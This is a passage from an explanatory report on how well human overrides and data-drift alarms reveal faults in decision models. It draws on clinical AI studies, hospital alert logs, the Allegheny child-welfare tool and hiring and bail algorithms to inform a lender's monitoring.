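Some of this behaviour may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found no difference in the clinicians' accuracy between the two labels.

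### What changes the two rates

Expertise often raises h. The clearest case is the mammogram readers, among whom the most experienced had a much higher h and nearly the same f. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors answered wrongly on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for online crowd workers. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the mammography pilot found no significant effect of experience, and in the endoscopy study experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. A lender that hires more experienced underwriters should therefore remeasure f as well as h.

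Time pressure can make errors larger without changing how often they occur. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and the rate was similar with and without time pressure. Under pressure, though, their estimates in these cases were further from the truth, which a count of overrides alone would not show.

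Effort also affects whether people correct wrong outputs. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work. If the lender asks underwriters for a written reason with every override, it will learn more about each override, but underwriters may correct fewer of the model's errors.

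The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, written explanations reduced f from 30% to 25%, while h changed little, from 40% to 38%. Participants made more correct decisions because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right. There was no sign that they had become better at spotting errors.

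The format of GPT-4's answers had a larger effect on the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation overrode 69–75% of the wrong ones. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, radiologists overrode a wrong first choice only 20–37% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other possibilities. However, GPT-4 also made different errors in each format. When the researchers kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage in accuracy.

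Telling people how accurate a system is can help, depending on the wording. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of image. In the first phase of one experiment, participants misclassified that type 29% of the time if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that it was 80% correct, and 13% if they had read that it was 20% wrong. The warning did not affect their performance when the AI was right, so it raised h without raising f.

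Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The overall score does not show whether h rose, f fell or both. An organisation using such a cue could also log the ratings as an early estimate of error.

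Seeing a model fail does not reliably make people more careful. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been right. Trust fell by only about 0.03 points per case on average, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, whatever their attitude to AI. The lender can't assume that underwriters will override a failing model more often the longer they work with it.

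### Green's critique of human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that people cannot do this reliably, because they follow inaccurate recommendations, reject accurate ones, and usually make outcomes worse when they override the algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias persists after training. As a counterexample, Green mentions the child welfare hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

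The experiments largely support him on individual decisions. In Mishra and colleagues' study, 68% of overrides rejected correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 cases where it differed from their first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33. If the lender's underwriters had the h and f that Choudhury and colleagues measured, only 14% of their overrides would correct an error.

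Monitoring, however, requires much less of people than oversight does. It needs only that h exceed f, even if most overrides are mistaken, and h exceeded f in all five experiments in the table. A user can even detect an error without being able to correct it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time, but each of those overrides still correctly flagged an error.

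This reply to Green works only if h and f stay roughly constant, and Mishra and colleagues' results show how easily they change. Participants who saw only the overall advice overrode it 35% of the time. When they also saw separate assessments of the photos and specifications, with explanations, the rate fell to 26%. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time for both groups. With the first group's h and f, doubling the error rate to 50% would have raised the override rate by only about three points, a third as much as the added assessments and explanations lowered it. Using those values to estimate the error rate from the second group's override rate gives about −54%, which is impossible.

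Green also warns that human oversight creates a false sense of security, and a stable override rate could do the same. Some of the guidance he reviews treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Staff who need to show that they sometimes disagree may override more outputs, both right and wrong. Since most outputs are right, most of the added overrides would be mistaken. Green proposes requiring agencies to provide evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An audit of h and f would give the lender part of that evidence.

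### How far the results apply to daily work

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than the lender's 5% because researchers need enough errors to study. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* explains that a 25% error rate keeps the AI mostly reliable while still letting researchers observe how people respond to its mistakes. At 5%, someone who reviews 20 cases would see one error on average. People who rarely see an error may check less carefully, which would lower h, or may trust the model more, which would lower both h and f.

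Studies with rarer errors are more reassuring, but they measure different things. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI that was wrong in 120 (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist who had been right without the AI adopted its error. This count can't be used to calculate h, because it leaves out cases that the pathologist also got wrong unaided. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, and the study concludes that overseeing cardiologists usually identified them.

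Participants in experiments often have less reason to check a model's outputs than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. In the studies that found bias, it was much weaker when experts did familiar work.

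Participants know that someone is studying their decisions, and most sessions are short. Cusacovich and colleagues told the physicians in advance that the study would assess diagnostic accuracy, and each physician saw only 20 patients. These conditions may have made them more careful than they would be after six months of routine use of the same assistant.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not separate the chatbot's right assessments from its wrong ones, so we cannot estimate h or f from it.

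## Hospital records: drift alarms and overridden alerts

Experiments with clinicians last hours or days, but hospitals have years of records from ordinary work. These records include the patient data needed to test for drift and a log entry for each warning that a doctor or nurse dismissed. Most of the evidence on drift comes from researchers running a detector on old data to see when it would have raised an alarm. The evidence on overrides comes mostly from alerts based on hand-written rules rather than models trained on data.

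### Drift alarms and accuracy

Researchers could study COVID-19 as a large, real shift with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from each image. Their drift detector combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs and used an MMD test to compare 500 recent cases with 500 earlier ones. Each set came from a 30-day period, and the two periods were 30 days apart.

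The detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, though with a delay. Meanwhile, the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) stayed roughly the same. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

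The alarm therefore came without a measured loss of accuracy, but the stable AUROC is only partly reassuring. AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients, so it would not change if every score rose by the same amount, even though many more patients would then cross the threshold for an alert. The reported AUROC was also an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19. A program extracted the labels used as true answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such automatic labels less accurate.

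The detector's sensitivity varied between groups of patients. With 4,000 images per sample, it detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of one sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. With 500 images per sample, it did not detect an increase in male patients even when they replaced half the sample. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

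Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm is useful even when accuracy looks stable, because the accuracy figure may come from an outdated sample. For example, a lender that audited a fixed mix of applications would miss the rise in errors that occurs when the share of applicants under 25 doubles. A drift alarm would prompt the lender to change the sample.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found drift alarms that coincided with a loss of accuracy. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, then tested for drift in its outputs. The detector flagged two changes at one hospital, where staff began to order fewer BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (a blood test for clots). The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients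 with respiratory diseases.

These patients may have been no different from earlier ones, but doctors had changed how often they ordered a test. The detector found no shift, however, when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of their troponin test, which detects heart damage. It raised no alarm for COVID-19 when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but it did in 14-day windows during April 2020.

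Changes in record-keeping can have similar effects. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examined records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. During this period, US hospitals switched from a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes to one of about 68,000. The researchers merged the codes into broad groups to make the two systems comparable, but the data still split into periods before and after the switch. Models that predicted deaths in one period did worse in the other.

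| Change | Drift alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, chest X-rays (Kore and colleagues) | Yes, after a delay | AUROC stable |
| COVID-19, admissions (Subasri and colleagues) | In April 2020 only | Higher if the model was updated |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests (Subasri and colleagues) | Yes | Fell for several groups of diseases |
| More sensitive troponin test (Subasri and colleagues) | No | No loss reported |
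| New diagnosis codes (Fernández-Narro and colleagues) | Yes | Fell |

None of these studies shows a drift alarm that warned a hospital before accuracy fell. The Boston data cannot show which came first, because the researchers analysed whole years and the anonymised dates could be off by a year in either direction. In Toronto, the alarms and the drops in accuracy occurred in the same periods.

The best evidence that alarms could be useful comes from a simulation in which Subasri and colleagues retrained their model whenever the detector found drift. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not at all. The reported gain over an unchanged model during the pandemic, 0.44 in AUROC, is improbably large, though a smaller improvement is more believable. A gain of 0.44 would mean that the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, although it had scored between 0.75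 and 0.87 for the main groups of diseases.

A drift alarm also doesn't show that the model uses the information that changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal representation of chest X-rays in six ways that could not affect the model's outputs. A drift test on that representation flagged all six changes.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

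The best-known case of a hospital switching off a drifting model began with complaints from nurses. The model was the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning model that many US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* explains that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital showed staff an alert when the score reached 6.

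In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

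The nurses were right that there were more alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure how many were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of those who remained, so the absence of healthier patients explains less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%. The rest could be correct alerts for very sick people, false alarms caused by COVID-19, or both.

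Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, considered the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift: a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19. Their explanation is plausible, but the alert counts alone cannot confirm it.

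A simple chart of the model's outputs might have raised an alarm before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients had an alert on an average day. An upper control limit three standard deviations above the average for those weeks would have been about 10.3%. The share of patients with an alert reached 10.6% the next week and 15% the week after, so it would have crossed the limit at least a week before Michigan paused the alerts. But this calculation pools 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would vary more.

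Drift tests compare a model with its own past, so they would not have revealed that the sepsis model was weak from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that an external validation at a large academic centre found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

### How often clinicians override alerts

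Most hospital alerts come from rules that people wrote, not from learned models. An example is "if the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy and the doctor orders a penicillin, show a warning". A clinician overrides an alert by closing it without doing what it recommends.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In the studies that checked whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or doctors usually compared a sample of overrides with the patients' records and clinical guidelines. They judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63–100% for allergy alerts and 0–95% for drug interaction alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug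 events.

Clinicians who override most alerts may therefore be nearly always right or mostly wrong to do so. The studies' results vary partly because their reviewers used different criteria. Some reviewers accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for continuing with a risky drug. But *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in primary care, found that doctors who gave an appropriate reason carried out the action they had promised less than two-thirds of the time.

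Override rates also vary widely in more recent studies. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors overrode only 22–29% of alerts, depending on the type of visit, in another Saudi sample that included 46,212 medication alerts.

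The largest of these datasets covers two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues counted 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017, of which clinicians overrode 95.2% (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022). On the wards, the system produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. About 80% of all alerts warned that a drug duplicated an existing order. For example, a doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths and could get several duplication warnings for one dose.

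Alert fatigue is usually blamed on floods of irrelevant warnings, an explanation that fits the Riyadh data imperfectly. Allergy alerts made up less than 1% of all alerts, yet clinicians overrode 91% of them, almost the same rate as for duplicates. Reviewers judged only 62% of the sampled allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 86% for duplicates. But clinicians overrode only 12% of stop-order alerts and 49% of a second, rarer kind of allergy alert, so they did not dismiss every alert automatically.

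Two pharmacists judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79%) appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so it overrepresented the rare ones. Weighting each type by its real frequency raises the figure to about 87%, or 3.66 million appropriate overrides and 0.57 million inappropriate ones. Clinicians accepted only 0.21 million alerts. Even if all of those deserved to be accepted, clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts they should have followed, so f in the override formula was at least 73%. The share of unhelpful alerts they overrode, h, was at least 94%. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on a sample of 37 duplicate alerts.

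An override rate this high is also nearly useless for detecting new faults, because it would rise by less than five points even if every alert in the two hospitals became worthless and clinicians overrode them all.

Clinicians may override an alert and still follow its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time and postponed it another 15%. Yet 50% of patients whose doctors could see the alert received an order in line with its advice, compared with 35% of those whose doctors could not. Many doctors probably dismissed the alert because it appeared as soon as they opened the patient's record, then acted on it later in the visit.

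The override rate also depends on who sees the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, but emergency staff overrode 4% of the warnings, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. A change in who prescribes could shift the overall rate, just as the lender's rate shifts when its more sceptical underwriters handle more of the work.

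### A jump in overrides at the Mayo Clinic

A hospital with hundreds of alerts cannot investigate every one that clinicians often override. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose which ones to investigate. They used data from January to June 2023 from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Its hospitals had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that users must respond to before they can continue working. The researchers left out alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies.

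Eleven of the 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had a steady trend over the six months, and users overrode them 95.0% of the time. The other three rose sharply, and users overrode them 95.3% of the time. The override rate for the remaining alerts averaged 74.9%.

A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff reviewed the eight alerts whose overrides had continued at a steady pace for months, and found several reasons for the overrides. Two alerts had badly chosen triggers. One, about suicidal thoughts, responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. The other, about emergency department treatment teams, appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. The most common alert was a reminder to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared about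 303,000 times, and users took no action 99% of the time, because doctors often saw it before the pharmacist had finished the first part of the check. Regulations or accreditation rules required several of the others, so the hospital had to keep them however often nurses dismissed them.

One of the three alerts with rising overrides warned staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and grew to almost 10% of all overrides. The expert panel didn't know the alert well enough to explain the jump, so the researchers formed two more groups.

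The technical group checked the alert's logic and found no errors or changes during the period. The second group, which included clinical staff and managers from the site, traced the jump to hospital policy. Around that time, the Mayo Clinic had ended its universal COVID-19 mask requirement and now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert had originally helped infection control staff keep a list of patients to check, but a later redesign also showed it to bedside nurses, who felt that handling it was not their job. Many of the nurses were new, and the site had unusually complex patients. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

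In this case, a rise in the number of overrides revealed a new problem that a high level alone could not have revealed. Ranking alerts by override rate would not have separated the three rising alerts from the eight steady ones, because their rates were almost identical. Overrides of the isolation alert rose because it appeared far more often, while users dismissed it at about the same rate as before. The hospital could have found the same jump by counting how often each alert appeared, without recording any overrides. The overrides added evidence that the extra alerts were not prompting anyone to act.

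For the lender, this means plotting the number of overrides and the number of recommendations of each type, as well as the rate. If the model recommends declining twice as many applications and underwriters still override the same share, the number of disputed refusals will double while the override rate for those recommendations stays flat.

The study covers a single hospital group and describes one investigation in detail. Al Wahsh and colleagues leave the long-term effects on alert fatigue and patients to later research, so it is not known whether the method improves care.

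### What override reasons add

The Mayo researchers used numbers to decide where to look, but they needed interviews to learn the cause. Comments that clinicians type when they override an alert can sometimes reveal the cause without interviews. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that told doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The rule also covered cyclosporine eye drops, which barely enter the blood. One user overrode the alert with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected the rule.

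Researchers first noticed the value of such comments by accident. Healthcare IT News, in *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, reports that a student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, noticed some comments that seemed odd, which led to the discovery of five malfunctions. For *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then searched systematically. For every rule with at least ten comments, they read a sample and classified the rule as broken, not broken but improvable, or not broken.

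According to *Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary by the software company Extract Systems, 62 of the 120 rules were broken and 13 could be improved. These 75 rules made up about a quarter of all the rules in the record system. Aaron and colleagues call this a lower bound, since rules with few comments can also be broken. But they relied on the comments to judge whether a rule was broken, so some of the 62 may have been merely unpopular.

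The researchers also compared three ways to rank the rules so that staff could check the worst ones first. A statistical classifier trained on the comments did best, followed by a simple list of irritated words. Ranking by the number of comments was worse than a random order. One likely reason is that frequent alerts collect many comments whether or not they are broken. Partners HealthCare now reviews the comments daily.

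Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in one year, an average of 239 for each alert, and reading them all takes time. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether a language model could summarise them. GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, and two physicians each summarised the same 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which were GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for accuracy (4.5 for both), and the experts found no invented content.

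The study did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find a broken alert. GPT-4 was instructed to group the comments into the main reasons for overriding. This works for common complaints, but a fault that affects few patients may produce only one or two comments that reveal it, and a summary of main reasons could leave them out. A hospital could instead ask a model to look for comments that contradict the alert's logic, such as one saying that a drug was given by an unexpected route.

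All of this depends on clinicians writing something useful, and in the Riyadh hospitals they rarely did. For each override, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add free text. For 38% of the 4.2 million overrides the choice was "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43% it was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides had any free text. Of those entries, 68% were meaningless, such as a single letter or "CCCC", leaving about one usable comment per thousand overrides.

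The contrast with Boston and Vanderbilt suggests that a comment box is not enough. On Riyadh's wards, doctors faced a compulsory menu about three times for every drug ordered, so they had good reason to click through it quickly. They may also have doubted that anyone would read what they wrote. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some menu options pass responsibility to another person, who often cannot see the reason. A lender could take less of its underwriters' time by asking for a written reason on only a random sample of overrides, and it could tell them what it changed as a result.

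### From rules to learned models

Much of this evidence also applies to learned models, because they depend on the same data as rule-based alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) lists changed codes and fields, software upgrades and faults in external systems among the common causes of broken alerts. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a learned model whose predictions become wrong when a routine update to the record system changes the definition of an input. Tiredness, habit and bad timing should also affect how users respond to learned models, since a nurse may not know or care whether a rule or a model produced a pop-up.

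Override rates for hospital alerts, such as 90% for pop-up warnings, do not predict how often underwriters will override the lender's model. A rule-based alert appears only when the rule detects a possible problem, whereas the lender's model makes a recommendation on every application, including thousands of routine ones.

A learned model can also work as intended and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags, whereas a rule that warns about eye drops has a fault that someone can find and correct. If the Epic Sepsis Model's scores were accurate probabilities, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours, so staff could dismiss nearly all of those alerts without revealing a defect. To detect one, the hospital would need labels showing whether more than 94 in 100 were false alarms. Comments are also less useful than they are for rules, because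 a model has no single line of logic that a remark such as "fever is from COVID" would show to be mistaken.

Learned models can also use clinicians' behaviour as data. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the sepsis model did no better than chance at separating high-risk from low-risk patients when it used only data from before they received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. With a model like this, data drift and user overrides are no longer independent signals. If doctors come to rely on the alert and order fewer tests on their own initiative, the inputs will drift and the model will lose the information it depends on.

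Monitoring overrides misses alerts that should have appeared but didn't, which is a serious weakness for both rules and learned models. Clinicians can't override an alert they never saw. Wright, Hickman and colleagues found such failures particularly difficult to detect. Comments exposed three of the nine malfunctions in the 2022 case series, and in all three the alert had appeared when it should not have. Another alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who were not receiving any. It failed to appear for smokers who used a nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contains the same drug as a pill for quitting smoking. The hospital found the fault only because one of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

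Slow drift in a learned model produces both false alarms and missed cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it gave about seven more false alarms than before and missed one more case of sepsis. Overrides might eventually reveal the false alarms, but the hospital would have to check patients for whom the model raised no alert to find the missed case.

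## Records from child welfare, courts, hiring and forecasting

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score for nearly every case, whereas clinicians see an alert only when a model issues one. When a data fault distorted the scores, the workers caught many cases whose scores were too low. The study of this episode by De-Arteaga and colleagues is the closest thing to a natural test of both data drift and user overrides as signals, because the fault changed the model's inputs and staff were free to override the results.

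### A data fault in child welfare scores

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records on everyone involved in a case to predict whether the county will remove each child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score, from 1 to 20, for any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

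Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history of welfare cases could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove a flag. A few inputs also differed for legitimate reasons, such as a change in which adult the county regarded as the perpetrator. The study covers 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a real choice.

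| Score on the screen | Cases | Investigated | What an override log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as mandatory | All | 66% | 34% overridden |
| Flagged as mandatory | Wrongly flagged | 57% | 43% overridden, but nobody knew which cases these were |
| 11–15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | Nothing, as there was no recommendation to override |
| 11–15 | All others | About 30% | Nothing |

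Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, the investigation rate clearly differed only among the highest ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a Maryland study in which judges received sentencing recommendations containing clerical errors. By contrast, those judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

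Later decisions suggest that the Allegheny workers were right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores and to 15% of the others. The people who made these decisions may have relied on the same records as the call workers, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

Unlike many users, the workers could still open the county's records and see the history that the tool had counted as zero, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. An underwriter who sees only the model's input fields would probably notice an income of zero, but a missing record of a default would look like a clean credit history. Workers hired after the tool was introduced might also do worse.

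The Allegheny study also uses "wrong" narrowly, to mean that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with the right data. Scores that are correct in this sense can still mislead. *Better Together* (2025), which reports a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, gives the Allegheny model an AUROC of 0.72, well short of a perfect 1. The Allegheny study does not show that workers can catch errors the model makes with the right data.

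A manager who monitored overrides during the fault would have seen very little change. If one flag in ten was wrong, workers overrode 33% of the correct flags, and the fault raised the overall override rate by only one point, to 34%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the county would need about 35,000 flagged cases in each period, three times the number of referrals in the whole study. Even if a quarter of the flags were wrong, it would need about 3,800.

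The workers' best corrections would not have counted as overrides, because a score of 13 came without a recommendation for them to reject. Tracking the overall share of cases investigated would not have helped either. It stayed at about 45% before and after the tool's introduction, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

A check for unexpected zeros could have caught the fault directly. Suppose 20% of families normally have a certain kind of record, and the faulty query finds it for only 10%. In a sample of 500 referrals, the share would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a ten-point drop would trigger almost any alarm. The county would need to use its historical records as the reference data, because if the fault was there from the first day, every week of live data would contain the same excess of zeros and nothing would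 appear to change. The county could also recalculate a sample of scores each week and compare them with those on the workers' screens.

### Whether overrides improve outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which scores were wrong but had limited information about what happened to the children. Researchers studying hiring, bail and sales forecasting can compare overrides with later outcomes, but they do not start from a known fault.

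Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for the same type of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked. The main outcome was how long recruits stayed, which matters because the median worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are paid training.

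The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. The exception rate is that count divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. For example, suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow passes over two greens for the yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 91,000 recruits and 445 managers.

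Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Recruits of a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed 6–7% less time than those of other managers at the same location. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

These averages could be misleading if some managers had weaker green applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. If the manager had been right to prefer a lower-rated applicant, that applicant should have stayed longer than the one passed over. Instead, greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer,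 but that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

The study's main weakness is that the firms' data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow, the records show an exception even though the manager followed the test. The result held in groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, which makes rejected offers a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

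Missing data are a more serious problem in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, which found, as mentioned earlier, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic US between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ended. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. But a detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so there is no outcome by which to judge the decision to detain.

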